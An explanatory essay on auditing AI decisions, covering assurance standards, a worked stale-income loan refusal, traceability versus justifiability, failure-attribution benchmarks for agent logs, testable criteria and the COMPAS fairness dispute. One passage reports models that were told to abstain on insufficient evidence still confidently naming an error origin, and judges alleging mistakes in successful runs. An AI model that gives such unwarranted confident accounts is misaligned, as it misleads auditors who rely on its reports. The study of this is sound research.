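# Auditability of AI decisions: showing that outcomes meet stated criteria

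## What it means to audit an AI decision

An audit of an AI decision is an independent, documented check on whether the decision met criteria set in advance. An AI decision is any output or action of an AI system that settles or shapes an outcome, such as a refused loan, a rejected job application, or a payment sent by a software agent. The method comes largely from accounting and the inspection of company management systems. AI researchers use much of the same vocabulary as those fields, but not always with the same meanings.

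Suppose a lender's system refuses any applicant whose monthly debts exceed 43% of monthly income. An applicant has monthly debts of 1,840 and a recorded monthly income of 4,000, so the system computes 1,840 / 4,000 = 46% and refuses the loan. The log is complete, with both figures, the limit, the software version, the time and the result. But the income figure is out of date. The applicant now earns 4,600 a month, so the true ratio is 1,840 / 4,600 = 40%, which is under the limit.

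Whether the refusal was correct depends on the criterion. It passes if the system only has to apply the 43% limit to the figures it holds, and an auditor can confirm this from the log alone. But if the lender may refuse only people whose current income puts them over the limit, the refusal fails, and the auditor needs evidence from outside the lender's system, such as a payslip, to discover this. The size of the error also matters, because debts of 1,840 reach 43% at an income of about 4,279. If the applicant had really been earning 4,200, the ratio would have been 43.8% and the application would still have been refused, despite the stale figure.

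The auditor can check this one refusal by repeating the computation or asking a loan officer to decide the case afresh, or can review a year of refusals and estimate how many relied on outdated incomes. Either way, the auditor needs access to the log, which the lender holds, and the payslip, which the applicant holds. The auditor then states a conclusion that a regulator, a court or the applicant may rely on. The decision is defensible if the lender can show them, with evidence, that it met the criteria that applied.

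### Criteria, evidence and who does the measuring

ISAE 3000 is a standard accountants use for checking things other than past financial statements. The New Zealand version, the External Reporting Board (XRB)'s *International Standard on Assurance Engagements (New Zealand) 3000 (Revised)* (2026), is open to read and took effect on 7 May 2026. Its central term is the assurance engagement, in which a practitioner gathers "sufficient appropriate evidence" and then expresses a conclusion meant to raise other people's confidence in the result of measuring something against criteria. How much it should raise their confidence depends on whether the engagement gives "reasonable" or "limited" assurance. In the loan case, the lender is the responsible party and the refusal is the "underlying subject matter". If the lender states that the refusal complied with its policy and a proper evaluation gives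 a different result, the difference is a misstatement.

ISAE 3000 uses the word "audit" for the checking of past financial information, not for this work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) also uses it for checks on how organisations manage their work. ISO defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" of obtaining objective evidence and evaluating it to determine how far the auditee fulfils the criteria. Its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) allow an auditor to take those criteria from laws, published standards or an organisation's own policies.

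Under ISO's scheme, an independent audit can be internal. The lender's own audit department could audit the refusal (a first-party audit), as could a bank that buys the lender's loans (second-party) or a financial regulator (third-party). Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that outsiders tend not to find internal audits credible, partly because companies rarely communicate the results. Even an outside auditor may be independent in only one respect. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) proposes grading audits on three scales, one each for the auditing party, the technical substrate that auditor and auditee may share, and the evidence. New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, but its definition of an independent auditor covers only the auditing party.

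XRB defines criteria as the benchmarks used to measure or evaluate the subject matter. For example, one company might measure customer satisfaction by the complaints it resolves to the customer's satisfaction, and another by repeat purchases within three months. Both choices are defensible, but they can give different results for the same subject matter. AI decisions add a source of confusion because the system itself applies a benchmark. The system uses the 43% limit to judge applicants, while an auditor uses the audit criterion to judge the system's decisions. The criterion "refuse only people whose current ratio exceeds 43%" is a stricter test of the lender than the limit as written. XRB also requires criteria to be suitable, which involves five characteristics, including relevance and neutrality, and to be available to readers of the conclusion.

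Evidence has to be adequate in quantity, which XRB calls sufficiency, and in quality, which it calls appropriateness. Quality means that the evidence is relevant to the question and reliable. An auditor needs more evidence where the risk of error is higher and less where each item is better, but more evidence may not make up for poor evidence. If the lender hands over the log, a backup of the log and a database export, each showing the income of 4,000, the auditor has three copies of one stale figure. A single payslip is better evidence of what the applicant earned than all three, although the log remains the best evidence of what the system computed.

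XRB gives some rules of thumb about reliability. Evidence from outside the organisation tends to be better than evidence from inside it, direct observation better than asking somebody, and a document from the time better than a later recollection. All of these have exceptions (an outside source can be uninformed or biased). The lender's log is a document from the time, but the lender's own system wrote it. Where two sources conflict, as the log and the payslip do, the auditor has to work out which further checks would resolve the conflict, perhaps a call to the employer. A signed statement from the lender's managers that their income data are current would not be enough, because XRB does not accept such statements as sufficient evidence on their own. If the evidence stays inadequate and no further procedure is practicable, the auditor cannot form a conclusion, even without any sign that something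 went wrong.

Either the auditor or another party can measure decisions against the criteria. In what XRB calls a direct engagement, the auditor obtains the debts and the income, calculates a ratio of 40%, and reports that the refusal breached the criterion. In an attestation engagement, another party measures first. For example, the lender's compliance team might review its refusals and state that all of them met the policy. The auditor would then test whether that statement is free of material misstatement, meaning errors large enough to matter to its readers. XRB wrote its detailed requirements for attestation engagements, but auditors may adapt them for direct engagements.

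Both forms occur with AI. Verma and colleagues recount that ProPublica, a US news organisation, did its own analysis of COMPAS, software the US justice system uses to predict reoffending, and found systemic racial bias against defendants of colour. In *Audits for Trust*, Fernsel, Kalff and Simbeck (2025) instead have the auditor compare the claims developers or deployers make about a system with its actual behaviour.

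The indirect route is especially risky in the loan case. If the compliance team recomputed every ratio from the incomes on file, an auditor could confirm all of the team's arithmetic and still miss the outdated income figure. The auditor would catch it only by insisting on a criterion about current income or by checking a sample of incomes against an outside source. Direct measurement does not rely on the lender's method, but it requires data that the lender or the applicant may not want to give, and enough expertise in lending to measure correctly.

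### What makes a decision auditable

Some audits cannot be done because the system has left no evidence to examine. Under XRB's preconditions, a practitioner may accept an engagement only if the criteria are suitable and the practitioner expects to be able to obtain the evidence, unless the law compels acceptance. AI researchers treat the ability to obtain evidence as a property of the system, which they call auditability, but their definitions of it differ noticeably.

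Verma and colleagues define auditability as a system's capacity for independent assessment against ethical, legal and technical standards, at any stage of its life. The conditions they list include documentation, traceable data and access to logs. Their definition covers the system as a whole but not its individual decisions. A lender could document its training data thoroughly, keep logs and open them to any inspector, and still have no record of when it last updated an applicant's income. The system would appear assessable even though nobody could properly assess its refusal of that applicant. The definition also gives no way to tell how much documentation is enough. Verma and colleagues quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who describes auditing as "an active process of making things auditable", in which the parties negotiate what will count as acceptable knowledge. On this view,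 engineering alone cannot settle whether a system is auditable.

*AuditMAI* (Waltersdorfer, Sabou and colleagues, 2024) defines auditability as an auditor's ability to obtain accurate and relevant artefacts, such as logs and design documents, that answer concrete questions about an AI system. It draws on two industrial projects. One was software that extracts key facts from environmental permits for a federal agency, where an auditor might want to know whether a particular run completed successfully. The other was a platform for sharing health data, where the questions included whether the check on users' consent had run during data collection.

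This approach is easy to put into practice because an auditor can write down the questions and check whether the artefacts needed to answer them exist. But answering the questions doesn't show that a decision met a criterion. For example, an auditor who asks which income a lender's system used may get an accurate and relevant answer, 4,000, without learning whether the lender should have used that figure. The approach also doesn't require auditors to be independent. Anyone authorised to examine the system counts as an auditor, and in the permit project all of the auditors were internal.

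The most formal of the definitions concerns agents, AI systems that act by calling tools, for instance to send emails or issue payments. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, separate accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal: somebody can determine whether the system complied with policy and who was responsible if it did not. Auditing is the process of working that out from evidence. Auditability is the system property that makes accountability possible, and a system has it when it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence. Nian and colleagues write the verdict of an audit as

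V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action under audit, c the context in which it happened, ν the finding ("comply" or "violate"), r the responsible component or chain of components, and σ the protection on the record against tampering. If the record cannot fill one of these places, the verdict is incomplete or nobody has reason to trust it.

A rule can also be undecidable, which means that the record lacks what an auditor needs to tell whether the system met it. In the loan example, testing the rule "refuse only if recorded debts exceed 43% of recorded income" requires the debts, the income, the limit and the outcome. The log contains all of them, and the result is "comply". A second rule might require the income figure to be less than 90 days old. If the lender's log has no field for the figure's date, that rule is undecidable for every loan the system has ever handled, and logging more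 events of the same kind will not help. Nian and colleagues prove more generally that if no relevant step in a record contains a field that a rule requires, nobody can decide the rule from that record.

Nian and colleagues' definition has the auditor determine compliance from the record alone, so a complete and well-protected record of the wrong income still gets a verdict of "comply". The definition covers only rules that a machine can check, and they give "Do not disclose information that could identify the customer" as an example of a rule it excludes. Thresholds for how complete a record must be are to be set separately for each deployment, and they give no empirical guidance on how to set them. They have tested parts of the scheme with tools they built themselves, but have not yet used it for a complete audit of a deployed system.

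A usable definition can combine the standards and independence from Verma and colleagues, the concrete question from Waltersdorfer and colleagues, and the test of decidability from Nian and colleagues. Auditability is then the property of a system and its records that lets an auditor decide whether criteria were met. The case of the stale income also requires a way to check the evidence itself, which Fernsel and colleagues make a separate requirement. They say an auditable system needs verifiable claims, evidence, and a way for auditors to validate the claims against the evidence, such as a technical interface for running their own tests. When they applied this to Moodle, a learning platform with a component that predicts which students will drop out of a course, they found that incomplete documentation, weak monitoring functions and a lack of test data limited its auditability.

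Auditability differs from transparency, which is the availability of information about how a system works and what it uses, and from explainability, which is about making its workings understandable to people. The lender could publish its 43% limit and truthfully tell the applicant that the system found the debts too high for the income, but the refusal would still be based on the wrong income. Verma and colleagues hold that an auditor can evaluate a system that is neither transparent nor explainable, although both qualities help.

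Monitoring is broader than auditing and has fewer requirements. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the word for any measurement of a system in operation, potentially continuous. Checking compliance with rules is one of its six categories of monitoring. A lender that charts its daily refusal rate is monitoring, even if no independent party is involved and the lender draws no conclusion from the chart. An auditor may find the chart useful later.

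### One decision, many decisions, or the organisation

An auditor can examine one decision, a set of decisions, or the organisation behind them, and a finding about one of these does not carry over to the others. If the lender claims that it never refuses anyone under the limit, the applicant with the stale income disproves the claim, but that one case is almost no evidence of how often such refusals happen. A finding that 98% of last year's refusals were correct does not establish whether any particular refusal was correct.

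In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examine what changes when an audit covers many actions instead of one. They call a claim about an agent auditable once someone has specified the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it, and the rule for deciding whether it holds. The records must be obtainable and have named writers. The definition is borrowed from ISAE 3000, with the policy as the criteria, the actions and period as the subject matter, and the records as the evidence. They set aside sampling, materiality and the auditor's independence, which a professional engagement would have to address.

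Their teaching example is an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. That is too vague to test, so they rewrite the claim to say that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 met version 3 of a policy, under which a person approves the recipient and the attachment beforehand. If the log of approvals is complete, one email without such an approval contradicts the claim. Supporting the claim is much harder, because the auditor needs evidence that the records captured every email in the period and then has to find that each one conformed. The lender would face the same asymmetry with a claim about a year of refusals. XRB also says that assurance in general is harder to obtain for a period than for a point in time.

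Some audits examine organisations rather than individual decisions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts with deep access to confidential information verify the safety and security claims of the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and evaluate those companies' systems and practices against relevant standards. It argues that testing a model in isolation can lead to the wrong conclusion, because risk also comes from computing hardware and governance, and can arise from systems that a company uses only internally. This seems right for the risks the paper addresses, such as the theft of a model or its use in cyberattacks, but an organisational audit does not settle whether a given refusal met its criterion. An audit of the lender might establish that staff are supposed to refresh income data every quarter and usually do,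 but they could still have missed the applicant's figure.

Auditability applies to single AI decisions and to sets of them. An organisation's procedures serve as evidence about those decisions, since XRB counts internal records as more reliable where the controls over them are effective. For example, an auditor who learns that a lender refreshes its income data every quarter has some reason to trust the incomes in its log, but has a reason to ask for payslips on learning that it does not.

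## Why tracing a decision is not the same as defending it

Traceability is the ability to link a decision to its inputs, the system version, the steps in between and the people responsible. The lender in the example could trace its refusal to a software version, a limit and two figures, but the refusal was still wrong if the lender was required to use current income.

Traceability, as formally defined, involves more than a chain of log entries. ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, a standard for software life cycles, defines it as the degree to which one can establish a relationship among "two or more logical entities", such as a requirement and the check that verifies it. A technical report on configuration management defines it as the degree to which each element of a software product "establishes its reason for existing". Design principle SA-8(22) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology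 (NIST) requires security-relevant actions to be traceable to "the entity on whose behalf the action is being taken".

Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, quotes all three and notes that they already go some way towards justification. But an element can exist for a bad reason, and an agent can do more on someone's behalf than that person allowed. Azarang argues that no tool working on the traced record settles whether the reason was good or the agent stayed within what the person allowed.

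### Provenance, traceability and justifiability

Azarang separates three levels. Provenance concerns where a thing came from, traceability concerns how things relate to each other, and justifiability concerns whether the evidence available at the time warranted the next step. Provenance and traceability records will accurately show the origins of a badly founded decision and connect it to its inputs, but only an assessment of justifiability can provide grounds for rejecting it.

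The levels come from work on promotions, in which a company moves an AI system from one environment to another, for instance from testing to live use. In the case that prompted the paper, an automated pipeline approved a promotion based on fourteen evidence records, all of which had an empty field where the system should have been identified. The only identifier that survived elsewhere was for a slot that two different releases shared. So there was evidence that some system had passed its tests, but not which one. None of the pipeline's own checks flagged this.

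A promotion is justifiable only if the software that goes live is the software that somebody evaluated, with the same system configuration (model version, instructions, tools, retrieved data and settings). The test results must come from that configuration, not a predecessor, and someone entitled to approve the promotion must have approved this one, in the right order relative to the evidence. If any of these conditions is not met, the check refuses the promotion. But the check is formal, so an approver who clicks "yes" without reading anything still passes it, as Azarang concedes.

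Defensibility is the ability to show a sceptical outsider that a decision met its criteria. It overlaps with justifiability, but a decision can have one without the other. If we apply Azarang's test to the loan, the refusal is justified, because the evidence the lender held at the time showed a ratio of 46%. But the lender cannot defend the refusal once a payslip shows that it breached a criterion about current income. Conversely, a lender that refuses someone on a hunch, with no income on file, has no justification at the time, but a payslip might later show that the applicant was over the limit. The lender could then defend the refusal if the criterion covers only the outcome, but not if it required the lender to check the income first.

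O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, formally define a defensible decision for content moderation at Reddit, where they work. A decision to remove or approve a post is defensible if it follows by valid inference from the post, the rules and the community's precedents, without any outside premise. It is robustly defensible when a rule directly authorises it, plausibly defensible when the rules are ambiguous but could reasonably support it, and otherwise indefensible. This definition is more precise than most in the area, but it takes the input as given. If it were applied to a loan application, for example, a decision correctly derived from a false income figure would count as robustly defensible, and a sceptical outsider would not accept that.

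### Four ways a fully traced decision can fail

The stale income is one example of a wrong input. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) includes an equivalent for AI agents. An agent has to update Record A, but an early component picks a valid reference that points to Record B. The lookup then resolves the reference properly and the update succeeds, but on the wrong record. The log can contain all of this without any step after the mistake looking faulty.

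Suppose the lender's managers had raised the limit to 48% and the software still used 43%. An auditor could catch this by comparing the logged limit with the current policy. An error in the policy itself is harder to catch. For example, the policy might count a kind of debt that the law forbids counting. The log and the policy would then agree, and only someone who checked them against the law would notice. Tools for tracing software are designed to leave this question out. Under the specification of in-toto, a framework for recording who carried out each step in building a piece of software, judging whether the planned steps are sound is outside the framework's role. PROV, the web standard for provenance records, which Azarang cites along with in-toto, imposes "no prescriptive requirements on the nature of plans".

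A system can have the right input and the right rule and still apply the rule wrongly. Agreement between the system and a human can hide this error. O'Herlihy and Català used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to audit more than 193,000 moderation decisions against Reddit's written rules. In about 6% of cases, the moderation model and the human moderator agreed on a decision, but the audit found no rule that supported it. Disagreement was also a poor guide to error. In a sample weighted towards contested posts, the moderation model and the humans disagreed 6,760 times, and the audit attributed only 1,311 of those disagreements (19.4%) to model error. All of these figures depend on how well one small model applies the rules, so I would trust the general pattern more than the exact percentages.

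Even a complete record can't show that a decision followed the policy if the policy is ambiguous. For example, an applicant with seasonal work might earn 4,000 a month averaged over the year and 5,200 this month. With debts of 1,840, the debt-to-income ratio is 46% on the average and 35% on the current figure. If the policy only mentions "monthly income", nobody can say which ratio the lender should have used. This differs from an undecidable criterion, where the rule is clear but the record lacks a field needed to apply it.

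Such cases are common on Reddit. In a sample representative of ordinary traffic, O'Herlihy and Català's audit flagged 18.3% of decisions as ambiguous. When they audited the same 37,286 decisions under more detailed versions of one community's rules, the ambiguous share fell by 10.8 percentage points, while the defensible share barely moved. The more detailed rules reduced ambiguity without any change to the decisions or the logging. They also argue that some ambiguity is deliberate, because it leaves moderators room to handle new situations, and they count plausibly defensible decisions as defensible. That seems generous to the person affected, because if the rules would have supported either outcome, an applicant learns only that the refusal was permitted, not that it was right.

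### Correct decisions that nobody can defend

A lender can also refuse a loan correctly and be unable to show it. Suppose the applicant really did earn 4,000 at the time of the refusal, but the log has no date for the figure and the lender kept no document to support it.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a version of this problem in programming. An agent finishes a code change, the tests pass, and a reviewer looks over a short summary of the edits. The change may well be fine, but the record may not show whether the tests exercised the behaviour that mattered or whether the reviewer ever saw the riskiest choices.

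Azarang found the same problem while checking 15 public software projects that use attestation, meaning signed statements that tie a finished program to the process that built it. Seven of them published only source code on the page where they declared this protection, so there was no finished program there to check. Azarang could test the claims of seven projects, and five held up from end to end. The untestable projects may be just as good, but someone looking at the release page can't tell.

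Zhu and Pu studied pairs of failed runs in which the error started in different places but the visible records were byte-for-byte identical. Someone who names a single origin might be right, but the record can't support the answer. They told five models to abstain when the evidence was insufficient. On the more detailed of these records, Claude Opus 5 still named an origin in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.4%, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in all of them. Telling the models to rule out rival explanations before answering lowered the rate to zero for Opus 5 and 38.9% for GPT-5.5, but DeepSeek and Qwen still named an origin in every case. An auditor who has a model read the logs should therefore ask which evidence rules out the alternatives, even when the answer sounds right.

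### How often a trace reveals what went wrong

Research on failure attribution has tested how much a trace reveals about an error. Researchers give a person or a model the log of a failed run and ask which component was responsible and at which step. This is only part of an audit, because it assumes that something went wrong. An auditor with a payslip can establish that the refusal breached its criterion without knowing which step caused the error. The lender needs to know the step to fix the system, and a court may need to know it to assign responsibility.

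Tracing a decision is harder than it sounds. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that a traditional program throws an exception at the point of failure, whereas an agent can fail silently and show the consequences many steps later.

The benchmark that started this line of work is Who&When. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together on questions that need web searches, files or code. They define the decisive error by a thought experiment. Write Z(τ) = 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Now replace agent i's action at step t with a correct one and let the later steps follow from it, which gives a new run τ′. The error is decisive if

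Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

and where several errors qualify, the benchmark takes the earliest. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs. They marked between 15% and 30% of their own labels as uncertain and then argued those cases through to a consensus.

Zhang and colleagues mostly tested GPT-4o. Showing the model the whole log at once worked best for finding the responsible agent, which it named correctly 53.5% of the time. Going through the log step by step worked best for finding the decisive step, but succeeded only 14.2% of the time. On short logs, the whole-log method found the step less often than random guessing would (about 13% against 19%). On the longest logs, with more than 90 steps, every method's accuracy fell to near zero. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 gave broadly similar results.

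The models did better in aggregate. In the one hand-built system, all three methods got many individual cases wrong but correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one most often at fault.

Newer models are much better at this, though far from reliable. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reported these results on Who&When. The short logs average 9 steps and the long ones 29.

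| Model | Step, short logs | Agent, short logs | Step, long logs | Agent, long logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 61.9% | 25.0% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 65.1% | 35.7% | 67.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 57.1% | 28.6% | 67.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 61.9% | 39.3% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 66.7% | 35.7% | 82.1% |

A method that first maps how steps influence each other does slightly better on the short logs. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Opus 5 used this method to identify the decisive step in 55.2% of short logs and the responsible agent in 71.2%, but it found the step in only 29.3% of long logs. The benchmark has just 58 long logs, so gaps of a few points between models mean little. The best published results find the decisive step in a little over half of short logs and about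 two fifths of long ones, though newer models may already do better.

Some of the remaining shortfall lies in how models answer. Zheng and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on seven small open models. On short logs, the probe for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model picked the right step 47.6% of the time, while the model itself was right 14.3% of the time with the best prompt. The model's internal activity therefore contained information that was missing from its answers. Probes are useful for debugging, but I doubt they would persuade a sceptical outsider, because they give each step a score without a reason.

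The original mistake can be hard to find because later steps often look worse. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) call this downstream contamination in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* In one log from the Who&When dataset, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12, lands on an irrelevant page, and spends the following steps trying to recover. These failed attempts are more conspicuous than the click that led to them. Their method passes suspicion back from later steps to the earlier ones they depend on. With a small open model, it found the decisive step in 47.6% of short Who&When logs and 34.5% of long ones, without seeing the correct answer to the task.

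The labels are also open to some doubt. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted failed coding runs from intermediate points and estimated the chance of success from each one. Four leading models had marked where they thought each run went wrong. For 66% of these marks, the chance of success did not drop at the marked step. Only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step, and models from different families agreed on the exact step in 21 of 57 cases. Because these labels came from models, the result does not directly discredit the human labels in Who&When. But the experts who made those labels also worked by reading logs, and reading a log is not enough to confirm a claim about what would have happened.

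### Would better logging close the gap?

There is strong evidence that fuller logs make failures easier to trace. The Who&When benchmark recorded what each agent produced but not what it had been shown. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that in at least 21% of its cases a developer could not reliably find the cause from those logs. Their own benchmark, TraceElephant, records the full inputs, prompts, tool results and configuration for 220 failures from three agent systems. When they hid everything except the outputs, their main method found the responsible agent 54% of the time and the decisive step 17% of the time. With full traces, those figures rose to 66% and 30%. The gain for steps was 13 percentage points; the 76% gain they report is relative. Re-running parts of the failed run added another three points.

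Zhu and Pu generated 312 runs, 216 of them with a planted error of the Record B kind, and showed models the same runs with different fields removed. With the full record, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both found the step where the error began 97.2% of the time, GPT-5.5 90.3%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 84.7% and Qwen 3.7 Max 33.8%. Zhu and Pu then kept only generic fields that fit OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for collecting logs and traces. All five models could still detect almost perfectly that something had failed, but none located the origin more than 0.5% of the time. About 99% of their answers pointed to the visible symptom instead. Removing only the content of the decisions also reduced accuracy at locating the origin to zero for every model. A team could easily have monitoring that detects every failure but doesn't show what caused it.

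So anyone who wants to defend decisions later should log what each component saw and what it chose. But the 97% comes from synthetic runs with one planted error and a list of candidate steps to choose from. When Zhu and Pu gave the same five models the natural failures in TraceElephant, the models found the decisive step only 9.6% to 24.3% of the time, though Zhu and Pu shortened long inputs to fit, which must have reduced accuracy somewhat. The difference between planted and natural errors may also explain the much better results on *Who&When Pro* (2026), a large benchmark of 12,326 failures, each made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then injecting an error. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) reports that attribution on the benchmark's single-agent runs is nearly saturated. The location of a planted error is known, whereas a real failure can involve several mistakes, some of them recoverable.

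The tests also give the model information that an auditor may not have. Every run in Who&When and TraceElephant failed, and in the main TraceElephant results the model also saw the correct answer to the task. Without the answer, accuracy at identifying the faulty step fell from 30.3% to 26.1%, even with full traces. A model that looks for mistakes also tends to report them. In Shen and colleagues' study, the two newest judges flagged mistakes in 8 of 10 and 10 of 10 successful runs. A lender with a sound decision and a complete log could still face a long list of alleged errors.

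Some faults lie outside the trace. When Yeh, Zhu and colleagues prepared 100 failed runs for *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), they removed 12 because the agent's behaviour had not caused the failure. That is reasonable in a test of how well agents' mistakes can be found, but an auditor cannot drop such cases, which may well include the stale income.

If the lender also logged the date of each income figure, a copy of the payslip and the version of the policy in force, an auditor could find most stale inputs and any limit that no longer matched the policy. The auditor still could not tell from the log whether the policy was lawful or which income the lender should use for the seasonal worker, because neither is a fact about the run.

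Even who was at fault can depend on something outside the log. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a second agent, whose job is to check facts, lets it through. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the decisive error is the invention, because it is the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues would attribute the failure to the checker, because the run was still recoverable until the checker missed the error. Both teams could read the same complete trace and blame different agents. To choose between them, an auditor needs to know who was supposed to check what, and someone must have decided that before the run began.

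## Criteria that a decision can be tested against

Two auditors with the same complete log can still reach different verdicts if the criteria for the decision are missing or too vague to test. XRB lists five characteristics of suitable criteria. The table pairs each characteristic with an invented criterion that lacks it, written for an AI system.

| Characteristic | What it means | A criterion that fails | Why it fails |
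| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance | The result helps its intended readers make decisions | "The lending model scores at least 90% on a public test of financial knowledge" | The score does not show whether the lender refused the right people |
| Completeness | The result omits nothing that could reasonably change those decisions | "No more than 2% of approved loans default" | A lender could meet it by refusing almost everyone |
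| Reliability | Different auditors get reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances | "The agent sends no inappropriate emails" | Auditors would disagree about which emails are inappropriate |
| Neutrality | The result is free from bias | "A refusal is wrong only if the lender upheld a complaint about it" | The lender controls the count of its own errors |
| Understandability | The intended readers can understand the result | "Mean log loss stays below 0.31" | Few loan applicants know what log loss is |

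Whether a criterion is suitable depends on the circumstances and the readers. The log-loss criterion might be suitable in a report for the lender's own engineers. The weight of each characteristic is a matter of professional judgement, but XRB rules out vague descriptions of expectations. An auditor cannot make up for an unsuitable criterion by promising less confidence in the conclusion, because the same criteria must be suitable for both limited and reasonable assurance.

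If only part of the subject has suitable criteria, the auditor may examine that part alone and make the restriction clear. An organisation could abuse this by submitting only the part where it does well, so XRB suggests considering whether the organisation has left out a more significant part with worse results.

### Making "fair and accurate" testable

Suppose the lender's policy says that "decisions must be fair and accurate". Nobody can test this until the lender decides which decisions the requirement covers, what to measure, what result is good enough, which cases are exempt and when it starts. Here is one possible version.

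| | Accurate | Fair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Population | All refusals of personal loans that the system issued without human review | All applicants for those loans whose documents show debts of 43% of income or less |
| Measure | Share of refusals where the documents show 43% or less | Share refused, calculated separately for men and women |
| Threshold | At most 1% | A difference of at most 1 percentage point |
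| Exceptions | Suspected fraud, and applicants with no income document from the past 90 days; the lender reports the number of each | The same |
| Start date | Decisions made from 1 January 2027 | The same |

The exceptions alone can determine whether the lender passes. Suppose the system refuses 10,000 people in 2027, none of them for fraud, and 500 have no recent income document. Among the other 9,500, the auditor finds 90 who were within the limit, or 0.95%, so the lender passes. If the missing documents later turned up and revealed 20 more mistakes, the rate would be 110 / 10,000 = 1.1%, and the lender would fail. The lender should therefore have to report how many cases it exempted.

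The start date prevents disputes about which limit applied to a decision. If the lender raises its limit to 48% in July, nobody can use the new limit to excuse a March approval that exceeded the old 43% limit, or to condemn a March refusal that was correct under it.

The choice of denominator matters even more. Suppose that only 2,000 applicants with recent documents were within the limit, and that the 90 wrongly refused people were among them. The lender could truthfully report that about 99% of its refusals were correct. It would also have refused 4.5% of the people who qualified. Both figures are reasonable measures of accuracy, but a 1% threshold gives a pass on one and a fail on the other. (Neither covers people the lender wrongly approved, which would need a measure of its own.)

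### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over AI fairness was about a similar choice of denominator. It concerned COMPAS, which scores each defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared scores that Broward County, Florida, recorded in 2013 and 2014 with public records of new arrests over the next two years. It treated scores of 5 and above as higher risk. These are its counts.

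| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffended | 1,901 of 3,696 (51.4%) | 966 of 2,454 (39.4%) |
| Did not reoffend, but scored higher risk | 805 of 1,795 (44.8%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
| Reoffended, but scored low risk | 532 of 1,901 (28.0%) | 461 of 966 (47.7%) |
| Scored higher risk, and reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 (63.0%) | 505 of 854 (59.1%) |

ProPublica concluded from the middle two rows that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, pointed to the kind of comparison in the last row, where a higher-risk score means roughly the same thing for both groups. If an auditor allowed a gap of 5 percentage points between the groups, COMPAS would pass on Northpointe's criterion, with a gap of about 4 points, and fail on the false alarms in the second row, with a gap of about 21.

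Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls Northpointe's criterion predictive parity and ProPublica's error rate balance, and shows that a tool cannot satisfy both when the groups reoffend at different rates. The argument rests on one identity:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- p is the base rate, the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of people scored higher risk who reoffend.
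- FPR is the false positive rate, the share of people who do not reoffend but scored higher risk.
- FNR is the false negative rate, the share of people who reoffend but scored low risk.

The identity follows from counting. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the tool correctly flags (1 − FNR) × pN of them. Multiplying that number by (1 − PPV) / PPV, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones, gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing the result by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

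Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend. The tool correctly flags 350 of them and wrongly flags 150 of the 500 who do not reoffend, or 30%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The tool correctly flags 210 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the 700 who do not reoffend, or about 13%. A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but people who do not reoffend are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group.

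A designer could raise the false positive rate in the second group to 30% as well. But then the tool would wrongly flag 210 people in that group, as many as it flags correctly, and its PPV there would fall to 50%. A tool can have equal error rates and equal PPV across groups only if the base rates are equal or it never flags anyone wrongly.

The racial disparity in COMPAS's errors also remained at a higher cutoff. When ProPublica counted only the "high" scores of 8 to 10, black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely rated high-risk.

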